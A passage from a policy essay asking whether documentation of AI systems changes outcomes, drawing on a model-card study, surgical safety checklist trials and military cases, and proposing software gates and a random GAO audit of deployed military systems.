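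### Does documentation change outcomes?

There is little direct evidence about how military AI is documented. Studies of civilian AI suggest that people often leave out the most useful information. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) covers model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and were much less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. This gives some support to the argument that better documentation encourages adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone used the models more safely.

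Surgery offers better evidence on harm, though it is a distant comparison. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals and found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The results may differ because the eight hospitals in the first study worked hard on how their teams used the checklist, while many in Ontario adopted it because the province made them report on it.

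The military cases suggest a similar problem. Analysts had noted the changes at the Minab school, and training exercises had exposed the weakness of Patriot's Mode 4, but nobody acted on the information in time.

Records are therefore more likely to work if an operation can't continue without them. The drone's software could be set not to run over the coast until an officer enters the date of a coastal test or signs an override. This would also give auditors firmer evidence than survey answers. GAO could pick 30 deployed systems at random and ask each unit for its record, the date of its last retest and the date it last operated using its fallback. If all 30 could produce them, GAO could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten deployed systems lacked them.
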